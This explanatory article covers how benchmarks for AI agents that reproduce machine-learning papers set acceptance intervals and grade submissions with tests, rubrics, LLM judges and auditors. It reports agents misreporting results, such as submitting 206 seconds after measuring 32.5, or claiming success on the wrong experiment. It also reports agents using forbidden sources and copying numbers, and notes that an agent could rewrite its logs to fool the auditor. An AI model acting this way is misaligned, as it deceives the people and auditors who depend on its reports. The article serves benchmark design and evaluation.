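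A benchmark score should come with a description of what the agent received. Gemini's 67.6% and 90.8% are both accurate scores for the same 1,029 tasks, but either would be misleading if reported alone as the model's ability to reproduce research. A benchmark builder who can't afford to test everything twice could refine a random sample of papers and report both scores for those. At ReproBridge's prices, preparing ten papers would cost about $1,400 in model fees, plus GPU time.

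## When is a reported number a fair target?

An agent can follow complete instructions correctly and still miss the published number. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so the same code gives a slightly different score on each run. The published score may come from a lucky run or from the best of several. Before using it as a target, a benchmark builder needs to know roughly how much the score varies between runs and whether other people can get close to the published one.

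### Splitting a score into its parts

Wang and colleagues describe each measurement in ReproBridge-Bench with a short formula:

Y = μ + D + ε

- Y is the number somebody gets from one attempt.
- μ (mu) is the average score the experiment would give if people ran it exactly as specified, over and over.
- D is the shift in the expected score that comes from departing from the specification, for instance by using the wrong batch size.
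- ε (epsilon) is the random variation that remains, which averages out to zero.

Suppose μ is 79.5, and an agent uses a wrong learning rate that lowers the expected score by 2 points. If the agent gets 77.9, then D is −2 and ε is 0.4. Averaging a hundred runs of the same code would remove nearly all of ε but leave D unchanged, so the average would be close to 77.5.

The average squared distance between an attempt and μ splits up in a similar way:

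E[(Y − μ)²] = (E[D])² + Var(D) + E[ε²]

The first term is the shift that all attempts share. The second is the variation between attempts that fill in missing details differently, and the third is run-to-run noise. If D is always −2 and ε has a standard deviation of 0.34, the terms are 4, 0 and about 0.12, so almost all the error comes from the wrong learning rate. Better documentation mainly reduces the first two terms.

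The published score has its own D and ε, since the authors may not have run exactly what they describe. A builder can't tell from a single score how much of its distance from μ is D and how much is ε without knowing how large ε usually is, and measuring that takes several runs.

### How to calculate an acceptance interval

An *acceptance interval* is the range of values that a benchmark counts as matching the target. CORE-Bench and ReproBridge-Bench both use a 95% prediction interval, calculated from runs that people did beforehand.

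Say people have run the experiment *n* times, and their scores have mean x̄ and standard deviation *s*. A new score will differ from x̄ for two reasons. The new run has its own random variation, with variance σ², and x̄ is only an estimate of the true mean μ, with variance σ²/n. These are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n), and the typical gap between a new score and x̄ is σ√(1 + 1/n).

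Nobody knows σ, so the builder uses *s* in its place. With only a few runs, *s* can easily come out too small by luck. To allow for this, the builder multiplies by a number *t* from a standard statistical table (Student's t-distribution), which is larger when there are fewer runs. The interval is therefore:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

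For example, suppose five runs give accuracies of 79.1, 79.4, 79.8, 79.3 and 79.9. Their mean is 79.5 and their standard deviation is 0.339. For five runs *t* is 2.776, and √(1 + 1/5) is 1.095, so the interval extends 2.776 × 0.339 × 1.095 = 1.03 in each direction, from about 78.5 to 80.5. An agent that gets 78.8 passes even though its score is lower than all five runs.

If the builder had stopped after the first three runs, the standard deviation would have been nearly the same, at 0.351. But *t* would have been 4.303, and the interval would have run from about 77.7 to 81.2, which is 70% wider. The number of runs matters a lot when it is small:

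| Runs | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 15.6 standard deviations |
| 3 | ± 5.0 |
| 5 | ± 3.0 |
| 10 | ± 2.4 |
| Very many | ± 2.0 |

CORE-Bench uses three runs and ReproBridge-Bench uses five. The two extra runs are worthwhile for any result that varies between runs, but runs beyond five add much less.

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is a range for μ itself. In the example, the 95% confidence interval is only 79.1 to 79.9. It shrinks as the number of runs grows. With a hundred runs, it would extend about 0.07 points either side of the mean, and most faithful runs would fall outside it.

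### What if every run gives the same number?

If all the runs agree exactly, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Suppose three runs all print 79.4187. An agent that reports 79.42 is off by 0.0013 and fails, as does one whose hardware rounds the last digit differently. This case is common in Siegel and colleagues' CORE-Bench, where 164 of the 181 questions have answers that don't vary. The formula alone would leave no room for rounding on any of those 164.

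Wang and colleagues solve this by always extending the interval at least 1% of the mean in each direction, so a result that comes out as 79.42 every time has an interval from about 78.6 to 80.2. This minimum sets the width on 197 of their 1,029 tasks. It makes no difference in the five-run example, because 1% of 79.5 is less than 1.03.

A percentage floor has two weaknesses. Its size depends on how the paper expresses the result. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the floor allows 0.99 points either way if the paper reports accuracy, but only 0.01 points if it reports the error rate. The floor is also zero when the mean is zero. A floor in the metric's own units, such as 0.2 points of accuracy, would avoid both problems, though the builder would have to choose one for each metric.

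The width of the interval can change scores considerably. Wang and colleagues regraded one round of results with 80% intervals, keeping the floor. With the papers' original code, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 67.6% to 47.7%, and Opus 5's fell from 89.2% to 82.0%.

With 80% intervals, one faithful run in five should miss by chance, but the four models failed only 8% to 13% of tasks with the refined code. The floor probably explains part of this difference. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the builders kept a task only if the published score was inside its 95% interval. When a task's five runs happened to agree closely, the interval was narrow, so the published score was more likely to fall outside it and the builders were more likely to drop the task. The remaining intervals are therefore probably somewhat too wide.

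### Which result should the agent reproduce?

A paper may report hundreds of numbers, so a benchmark's builder has to choose which to use as targets. RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al.) uses the cheapest configuration that still supports the paper's central claim. It records the configuration, the metric, the published value, the data it was measured on, and what counts as a match. The agent isn't given the configuration and has to work it out from the paper.

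SharpZO's central claim is that its two-stage method can adapt image-and-text models using only forward passes, without the backward pass that training normally needs. The target is 79.42% accuracy on the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten classes, using a particular version of CLIP and 16 training examples per class. The builders estimate that this configuration needs 0.07 H100-hours, or about 14 cents at their prices.

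A target's number also has to match its experimental setup. The instructions for RECLAIM's classifier give two examples of mismatched targets, neither of which an agent could reach honestly. One pairs a published speedup of 2.37 times with a setting that can't produce a speedup that large. The other pairs a run on a single dataset with an average over 19 benchmarks.

Choosing the cheapest configuration keeps the benchmark affordable but leaves the headline result untested. Salunkhe and colleagues note that headline results usually come from a paper's largest model or full set of benchmarks. A match on EuroSAT is no evidence that SharpZO works on other kinds of images, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. This matters less if the aim is to compare agents, although an agent that can handle a ten-minute experiment may fail at a two-week one. It is a serious problem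 if the aim is to check papers, because readers rely on the headline result.

### When a fixed tolerance is too wide or too narrow

Nobody reran RECLAIM's experiments before the agents did, so its builders have no standard deviations to work with. For the 62 targets that are single values, they use the tolerance in the paper if there is one, and otherwise accept anything within 5% of the published value. Applied to the earlier example, the three benchmarks' rules give quite different ranges:

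| Benchmark | Rule | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 95% prediction interval from three runs | 77.7 to 81.2 |
| ReproBridge-Bench | 95% prediction interval from five runs, at least ± 1% | 78.5 to 80.5 |
| RECLAIM | ± 5% of the published value (here 79.5) | 75.5 to 83.5 |

RECLAIM also centres its range on the published score, while the other two centre theirs on the average of the reruns. If the published score came from a lucky run, a range centred on it is too high for everybody else.

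A five percent tolerance is sometimes far too wide. TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, has a target score of 98.89 out of a possible 100. The accepted range is 93.9 to 103.8, which includes impossible scores above 100. When an agent ran the experiment with five random seeds, every score was between 98.88 and 98.92.

The target for LayerNorm Scaling, a method for training language models, is less fair because an agent could match it without implementing the method, which is the paper's entire contribution. The target is a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 25.76, and the paper reports 26.73 for the same model without the method. The accepted range of about 24.5 to 27.0 includes both numbers.

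This could easily have happened, because a mismatch between capital and lower-case letters in the released code meant that the command to turn the method on had no effect. The agent in this run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, noticed and fixed the bug, then trained the model both ways. It got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without, and RECLAIM counted the paper as reproduced. But the advantage had shrunk from the published 0.97 to 0.14, and each version was trained only once, so this result is very weak evidence that the method helps.

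A benchmark builder can catch this problem in advance by checking whether the score of the best competing method in the same table also falls inside the interval. If it does, the target should be the difference between the two methods' scores, or the interval should be narrower.

In 21 of RECLAIM's papers, the agent has to show that a method beats a baseline by any margin, even 41% against 40%. This avoids the LayerNorm Scaling problem, but a useless method will beat its baseline about half the time by luck. Requiring a gap larger than the normal variation between runs would be fairer, but that again requires knowing the variation.

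A 5% tolerance can also be too narrow. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in 76 of 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. They acknowledge that they can't tell how many of those misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random seeds or different hardware.

### Why can a score be too good?

ReproBridge-Bench uses two-sided intervals for all its tasks, so an agent that does better than the published result can fail. The agent's job is to run the same experiment as the paper, and an unexpectedly good score suggests that it ran a different one. It might have trained for longer, used an easier test set or turned on an extra component.

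The last of these happened in RECLAIM with TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of cities. The target, measured with an optional component called MVDF turned off, was an optimality gap of 3.25%, meaning that the routes were 3.25% longer than the best ones. Qwen3.6-27B passed "False" to the script to turn MVDF off, but the script converted any text to "true", so MVDF stayed on and the gap was 2.86%.

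The agent worked out the cause but then lost track of it. It described 2.86% as better than the published result and reported success. The paper reports the same 2.86% for TTPL with MVDF on. A rule that accepted every gap below 3.25% would have passed the wrong experiment. RECLAIM's 5% range, from about 3.09% to 3.41%, excluded the agent's result.

The drawback is that an agent can fail because it made a real improvement, such as fixing a bug that had lowered the reported score. A benchmark builder who wants to reward improvements should set a different task, as FrontierCS 2 does by asking agents to beat the original code. In RECLAIM, besides the 21 comparisons with a baseline, 14 targets are thresholds that a run only has to clear, so about a third of the papers have no upper limit on the score.

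### What happened when people reran 1,463 results?

The best way to find out whether a number is a fair target is to have people try to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,463 results before choosing ReproBridge-Bench's tasks. Five people reran each result, starting from the same commit, and couldn't use each other's scripts or measurements. They could use coding agents as long as they inspected the code that ran.

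Other rules kept the published score from influencing the reruns. If a paper didn't specify the seeds or the number of repetitions, each person had to choose them before seeing any results. Nobody could repeat a valid run until its score came close to the published one, or discard a run just because its score didn't. The five also checked each other's setups against the paper before combining the scores.

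| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score inside the interval, reruns close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Published score inside the interval, reruns more spread out | 328 | 22.4% |
| Published score outside the interval | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing, or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The first two rows, 70.3% of the results, became the benchmark's tasks. The other 29.7% would have been unfair targets, at least for an agent working with the same code and computers. A benchmark that copied every number from the papers' tables would have included them and counted failures to reproduce them against the agents.

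Up to a third of the 183 mismatches could be due to chance rather than mistakes in the papers. People managed to run 1,212 of the results, and a 95% interval should exclude about 5% of correct published scores, or roughly 60 of them. This estimate is rough because results from the same paper tend to fall outside their intervals together, and the floor makes some intervals wider than a true 95% interval.

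More surprisingly, the second row shows that for nearly a third of the results that counted as reproduced, five people who followed the same setup got scores that were "spread out", meaning that the highest and lowest differed by more than 10% of the published score. (The row also includes 21 results with a published score of zero, for which the percentage has no meaning.) When five runs are that far apart, the formula always gives an interval that extends at least 10.7% of the published score in each direction.

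There is little sign that such wide intervals make the variable tasks easier. With the original code, Opus 5 succeeded on 88.9% of the stable tasks and 89.9% of the variable ones, while Gemini did slightly better on the stable ones. The two groups contain different experiments, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of interval width.

Some accepted ranges are so wide that they test almost nothing. Several tasks from the WBMM paper ask how long one pass through the training data takes, which depends on the machine, its storage and whatever else is running. In one task, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but submitted an estimate of 206 seconds, and both numbers were within the accepted range. Only an audit of how the agent produced its number could reveal the problem.

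Reruns can also produce a misleading interval. If all five people misread the paper in the same way, their scores will agree, but the interval will be in the wrong place. Checking their setups helps catch this. If the code fixes the random seed, the reruns will be almost identical, and an agent that chooses a different seed may miss the very narrow interval without having made a mistake. The builder should either tell the agent which seed to use or vary the seed in the reruns.

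### Can two people use the same metric and get different scores?

Two people with the same model outputs can calculate different scores under the same name. The classic example is BLEU, which was the standard score for machine translation for many years. It counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one, so the score depends on how the text is split into words. One program might treat "state-of-the-art" as a single word, while another treats it as several.

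Matt Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, compared common ways of calculating BLEU and found differences of up to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse the order of two similar systems. Post also released SacreBLEU, a program that splits the text in a standard way and prints a line recording its settings. Publishing that line with the score removes most of the ambiguity.

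ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, has the same problem. Suppose a human summary is "the model runs quickly" and a program writes "the model run quickly". Three of the four words match, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives 0.75. But many people first apply stemming, which removes word endings, so that "runs" becomes "run". All four words then match and the score is 1.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to recalculate the score, and many relied on software that computes ROUGE incorrectly. Because authors rarely cite the software they used, readers usually can't tell which scores are affected. An agent that computes ROUGE correctly could miss a published score only because the original software was wrong.

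Newer metrics also have settings that can change the score. CQ-DINO, a system that finds objects in pictures, has a RECLAIM target of 46.3% average precision, which combines how many objects the system finds with how many of its guesses are right. The scoring in that run considered up to 300 guesses per picture instead of the usual 100.

In that attempt, the standard scoring program also ran out of memory, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote its own version that handled the object categories in batches. It confirmed that the two programs gave identical results on 3,000 pictures. On the full set, its version gave exactly 46.3%. RECLAIM still failed the run because the target called for training the system, and the agent had evaluated the paper's trained model instead. Builders who rewrite a metric for their own grader should also compare the new program with the old one on a small sample, which takes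 little compute.

### What should a builder look for in a metric?

A reported number makes a good target if the paper or its code settles five things:

- The exact test data. SemCoT, a method for making language models reason more briefly, has a target of about 46% on a set of arithmetic problems called SVAMP. The paper says the test set has 300 problems, but the file the authors released has 200. Accuracy on 200 randomly chosen problems has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while RECLAIM's tolerance here is only 2.3 points, so the choice of problems could decide the outcome.
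- How to combine several results into one. The paper should say whether the number is a mean, a sum or the best of several runs, and what to do if one of them is undefined. In AuxiliaryMCMC, one sampling run got stuck and had no valid score, which made three of the averages undefined as well.
- The number of seeds and how to choose them. The average of five independent runs varies less than half as much as a single run, so an interval calculated from five-seed averages is too narrow for an agent that uses one seed.
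- The scoring code and its version, with any settings that change the result.
- How much the result varies. The authors may report a standard deviation, but it should describe the same quantity as the target, on comparable hardware. Measurements of speed are the hardest to pin down. A ratio, such as how much faster one method is than another on the same machine, is usually a safer target than a time in seconds.

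A builder can often get the first four from the code or the authors. If the authors didn't report the variation, it is harder to supply because somebody has to run the experiment several times. If the experiment is expensive, that may be a good reason to choose a smaller target.

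## How is a submission graded when a matching number is not enough?

An acceptance interval can show that an agent's number is close to the expected one, but not how the agent got it. Wang and colleagues point out that two different procedures can have the same average score, so an agent can run the wrong experiment and still get the expected score.

A matching number is often not enough. In one round of ReproBridge-Bench with the papers' original code, Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted 869 numbers inside the accepted ranges, but an AI auditor rejected 173 of them, or one in five, because of how Gemini had produced them. The auditor also rejected 43 of Opus 5's 961. A grader that checks only the number would pass these rejected results. It would also fail agents that run a faithful experiment but miss the target, which is common too and happened in 76 RECLAIM attempts.

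Benchmark builders therefore look for other evidence by testing the agent's code, grading it against a list of requirements, comparing it with the authors' code, or reviewing the records of the run.

### Unit tests: LMR-Bench

A unit test runs one piece of code on a fixed input and checks the output. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses unit tests to grade 28 tasks from 23 papers on language processing. Twelve researchers chose papers with well-maintained official code and got each repository running in a Docker container. They then deleted the code for one of the paper's algorithms and recorded what the original returned on about three inputs. The agent gets the paper, the rest of the repository and a description of the missing function. It passes if its function's outputs match the original's on every input.

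Some tasks involve prompting a language model. Because the output is free text, the test for these tasks requires only a minimum similarity to the recorded answer rather than an exact match.

Unit tests take little compute and accept any correct solution, however it is written. But testing only three inputs can easily miss a mistake that a fourth would reveal. The expected outputs also come from the released code, so a function that follows the paper can fail if that code differs from the paper. And since nobody runs the full experiment, passing the tests is not evidence that the agent could reproduce the paper's results.

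Yan and colleagues therefore added an LLM judge, which compares the agent's function with the original and sorts it into one of three classes: completely correct, sound logic with a faulty implementation, or wrong logic. Four people sorted the same functions. The first three rows below are for models that got the paper and the relevant code in a prompt, and the last three are for the same models in the OpenHands scaffold.

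| Model | Passed the tests | Completely correct, according to the judge | Completely correct, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o in OpenHands | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1 in OpenHands | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini in OpenHands | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% |

These models are long out of date, but the differences between the columns are still instructive. Without a scaffold, GPT-4.1 passed the tests on 12 of the 28 tasks. The judge considered only two of its functions completely correct, while people accepted nine. Yan and colleagues think the judge relied too much on similarity to the original code and rejected valid alternatives. People, by contrast, sometimes accepted plausible code that gave the wrong output.

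The judge and the human graders put a function in the same class 62.5% of the time, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "over 70%" without explaining the difference. Two graders who assigned the three labels at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed about 39% of the time, so 62.5% is only moderate agreement. Yan and colleagues conclude that tests and a judge together approximate human judgment well, which seems too generous.

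### PaperBench: 8,316 requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades submissions with rubrics instead of unit tests. A unit test needs a known function with known outputs, but the agent writes the whole codebase and can organize it however it likes. Each of the 20 papers, all selected as Spotlights or for talks at ICML 2024, has its own rubric. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each graded as met or not met.

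They wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They started with the paper's main contributions and kept splitting them into smaller parts, until they estimated that an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The result is a tree, with the whole paper at the top and single requirements at the ends of the branches. Those requirements come in three types:

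- **Code development:** the agent has written what looks like a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- **Execution:** a particular experiment has actually run.
- **Result match:** the output supports a particular finding. One of these requirements is that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup, so a result can be a trend and not just a number.

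Every part of the tree has a weight that reflects its importance to the paper, not its difficulty. The score of a larger part is the weighted average of the parts below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose PaperBench grades a paper with a main method (weight 3) and a side experiment (weight 1). The main method has three requirements: writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the result (weight 2). An agent that meets only the first two gets (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50% for the main method. If it never starts the side experiment, its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 37.5%, even though it matched none of the paper's results. A PaperBench score is therefore not the share of results an agent reproduced.

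The agent doesn't see the rubric. It gets the paper and an addendum, in which the authors clear up vague points and say which parts of the paper are out of scope. It may use the internet but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication of the paper. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 runs had used a forbidden source, and gave those runs a score of zero.

### Why PaperBench runs the code again

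Each submission must include a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. When the agent has finished, the grading system copies the submission to a new machine with one GPU and runs the script. Only output from this run counts as a result. An agent can't get credit for a table that it typed in or for code that works only because of a file left on the original machine. Without the script, the agent gets no credit for execution or results.

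A successful rerun on a new machine doesn't prove that the script runs the experiment, since it could just print a stored number. The judge might not detect this when it grades results, because it has the script, the logs and the output files but not the rest of the source code, which it has only when grading the other two types of requirement.

Rerunning also takes more compute as the experiments get longer. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for each rerun, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few agents in 2025 got as far as serious training.

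### How good is PaperBench's judge?

Grading one submission took human experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge. It grades one requirement at a time, using the paper, the full rubric and the submission. Many submissions are too long for the model to read in full, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. If important code is in a file outside the top ten, the agent may lose credit for work it did.

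Starace and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with their own hand grading of partial replications of five papers, a test they call JudgeEval. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right) with recall (the share of actual positives that it found). A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.49 on this test.

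| Judge model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it was nearly as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. It agreed with the human grades on 83% of requirements. A paper has 416 requirements on average, so if the judge's mistakes are unrelated and go in both directions, most of them cancel out in the total. Mistakes with a common cause don't cancel. For instance, a judge that overrates tidy code would give every tidy submission too high a score. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges on submissions designed to fool them, which JudgeEval doesn't include.

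Yan and colleagues object that PaperBench relies entirely on an LLM judge and has no unit tests. The clean rerun partly answers this objection by giving the judge real output to examine, but the judge still has to interpret that output.

### PaperBench's first scores

In the main test in 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and o1 averaged 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues changed the scaffold to prevent agents from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps, o1's average rose to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

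They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people had overtaken it by the end of the first day. The human score is a useful reference point because even a capable person falls well short of 100% in 48 hours.

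A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the rerun and grades only the code development requirements, which cuts the cost of grading from $66 to about $10 per paper. On this version o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the correlation between its two sets of scores was only 0.48. A judge's approval of the code is therefore a poor guide to whether the experiment works.

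### Can a model write the rubric?

Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics, which limits how far the method can scale. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write the rubrics. Their benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to produce the figure from its own experiment.

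Few modern experiments fit in an hour on a seventh of a GPU, so the agent often has to design a smaller version, and its numbers will then differ from the paper's for good reasons. The model that writes the rubric doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric describes the paper's claim and not details such as exact values and axis ranges. The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five points:

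- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
- whether the agent was honest and followed its instructions

The judge is itself an agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex. It has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the tested agent's files and a full record of that agent's work. It can also rerun the code, which makes it more thorough than a judge that only reads.

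The final score is the average of the five points, which seems too lenient towards cheating. An attempt that gets 0.9 on the first four and 0 for honesty still averages 0.72. A judge that spots cheating would probably lower some of the other scores too, but the averaging doesn't require it.

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues paid researchers to rank several attempts at the same figure from best to worst. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is easier to interpret as the chance that two rankings put a given pair of attempts in the same order:

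| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself, on a second try | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge, without a rubric for each task, with people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The judge is consistent, but it agrees with human experts only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Falck and colleagues chose the tasks on which their two judges disagreed most, so agreement on typical tasks may be higher. The experts also often disagreed with each other, so no judge can agree closely with all of them.

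Falck and colleagues need consistent scores because they use them to train an agent, and noisy scores make training unstable. Training also makes any systematic mistake in the scores more harmful, because the agent can learn to raise its scores in ways that an expert wouldn't value. People ranked the trained agent first in 29 of 41 sets of attempts where the judge strongly preferred it to two leading models, which is some evidence that this didn't happen. But because Falck and colleagues picked only sets where the judge had a strong preference, the result doesn't show how often people would agree with it on ordinary ones.

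### Comparing a submission with the authors' code

A judge can also grade without a detailed rubric if it has the authors' repository as an example of a correct answer. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference the example makes. Its system, PaperCoder, wrote repositories for 90 papers from three large machine learning conferences, working from each paper alone. A judge running o3-mini listed the parts that each paper's code needs, marked how serious any faults were, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Each repository's final score was the average of several, because the same judge can give different answers on different tries.

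The judge graded every repository twice, once with the authors' code for comparison and once with only the paper:

| Conference | PaperCoder, compared with the authors' code | PaperCoder, paper only | Authors' own code, paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3.68 | 4.73 | 4.84 |
| ICML | 3.72 | 4.73 | 4.80 |
| NeurIPS | 3.83 | 4.77 | 4.83 |

Scores given with and without the authors' code have a correlation of 0.79, and Seo and colleagues conclude that a judge can grade submissions without that code. This conclusion is reasonable for ranking systems. Both kinds of score also largely agreed with the papers' first authors, who ranked repositories for their own papers. The rank correlations with the first authors' rankings were 0.78 for scores given with the code and 0.73 for scores given without it.

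But the scores themselves are about a point lower when the judge is given the authors' code. With only the paper, the judge scores PaperCoder's work almost as highly as the authors' own. Seo and colleagues infer that the two are close in quality. It could equally mean that the judge can't tell what is missing, since many details appear only in the code. Giving the judge the code introduces a different bias, because it may then mark down a valid alternative to that code, as the judge in LMR-Bench apparently did.

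The authors' code also scores high partly because of how the papers were selected. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o score the repositories from each conference and kept the 30 with the highest scores.

The judge only read the code in both cases. When Seo and colleagues ran PaperCoder's repositories for ten PaperBench papers and graded them with the full rubrics, the average score was 28.5%. The papers were different and the scale was stricter, but that result is hard to reconcile with 4.7 out of 5.

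### RECLAIM: tracing each number to a run

Unlike these methods, an audit starts with where a particular number came from. In RECLAIM, the auditor is Claude Sonnet 5, which gets the target, a rubric that is the same for every paper, and a folder with the agent's report, commands, logs and output files.

Salunkhe and colleagues instruct the auditor to treat everything in the agent's report as unproven. For each number, the auditor looks for the command that produced it and checks that the command used the right data, settings and scale. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor can write its own script to recalculate the score from the saved outputs. It doesn't repeat the experiment, which could take up to 96 H100-hours.

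It then gives a score from 0 to 10, and a short program turns the score into a verdict:

| Score | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Ran the right experiment and met the target, with minor caveats at most | Reproduced |
| 6–7 | Ran the right experiment but missed the target, or left part of it unresolved | Partial |
| 2–5 | Ran something that failed, stopped too soon or strayed too far from the target | Not reproduced |
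| 1 | Left too little evidence to grade | Unverifiable |
| 0 | Broke the rules on honesty, for example by submitting a number from the paper | Disqualified |

A faithful run that narrowly misses the target number can therefore get a 7, while a perfect match with a false account of how it was produced gets a 0. The program also overrides the auditor's score in some cases. It sets the score to 0 if the auditor reports a serious violation, and to 1 if the auditor awards a 6 or more but says it couldn't confirm that the code ran. These rules disqualified 53 of the 396 runs that started.

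To check the auditor, three people graded all 396 runs without seeing its scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts have an F1 of 0.82. Salunkhe and colleagues compare this with the 0.83 of PaperBench's judge, but the RECLAIM result is better than the comparison suggests. Fewer than one run in five counts as reproduced, so random guessing at that rate would give an F1 of only about 0.2.

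The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. If its errors are evenly split between false confirmations and missed reproductions, about 13 of those 73 are wrong, and it missed another 13. The overall success rate would then be about right, but a reader couldn't rely on the verdict for any one paper. Only one person graded each run, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

The agent can write to the folder that holds the logs used as evidence, including the list of commands. Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect a change, so an agent that rewrote its logs carefully enough could fool the auditor.

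### ReproBridge: a finder and a refuter

Wang and colleagues guard against this by recording when each step happened and, where possible, a hash of each script and output file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes. The auditor can use these records to check that a result came after the run that supposedly produced it, and that nobody has edited the file since.

Their audit is set up as an argument. A program first looks for anything suspicious. One AI session, the Finder, then reads the code and logs and proposes specific violations. Another session, the Refuter, tries to show that each accusation is wrong, for instance because the task allowed what the agent did. If the evidence is still in dispute, a panel considers it. The auditor can reject a result on five grounds:

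- The agent copied the number without measuring anything.
- It replaced the intended measurement with a different one.
- It used the right formula but changed one of the values that go into it.
- It looked at several outcomes and chose which one to report.
- It calculated the wrong statistic.

The auditor must also point to the evidence and show that the violation affected the result. Doubtful cases count in the agent's favor, which is sensible for an accusation of cheating but lets some invalid results through.

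Wang and colleagues measured how many. They picked eight papers at random, and two people checked all 409 tasks from them, with both the original and the refined code. That made 818 outcomes, of which the reviewers judged 39 invalid. They then compared two auditors with their own verdicts:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outcomes caught | 31 | 24 |
| Invalid outcomes missed | 8 | 15 |
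| Valid outcomes rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| Recall | 79.5% | 61.5% |

Precision is the share of rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of invalid outcomes that the auditor caught. Both auditors rarely reject a valid outcome, with 4 mistakes in 779. They differ in how many invalid outcomes they miss. Wang and colleagues use the Codex auditor for their main scores. It accepted eight invalid outcomes and rejected four valid ones, which changes the totals by only about half a percentage point on net.

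### Should a model audit its own work?

Both auditors also went through every number in the accepted ranges from one round of the main test. Their verdicts on the four models, adding together the attempts with original and refined code, were quite different:

| Model that did the work | Numbers in range | Rejected by GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejected by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,807 | 179 | 122 |
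| Sonnet 4.6 | 1,773 | 86 | 47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1,800 | 51 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 1,952 | 53 | 0 |

Opus 5 rejected none of its own results but 47 of Sonnet 4.6's, so it wasn't simply favoring models from the same company. One possible explanation is that an auditor tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. The human check can't settle this because it covered only one outcome per task and condition, not the work of all four models.

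The choice of auditor changes individual scores but not Wang and colleagues' main finding, since all four models did better with the refined code under either auditor. With the original code, Opus 5 succeeded on 89.2% of tasks when the Codex auditor graded it and 93.4% when it graded its own work. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to use an auditor from a different developer, as RECLAIM does.

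### When 32.5 seconds became 206

In three of the WBMM tasks that time one full pass through the training data, an agent's program printed times of about 32.5, 53 and 92 seconds, but the agent submitted 206, 335 and 579.

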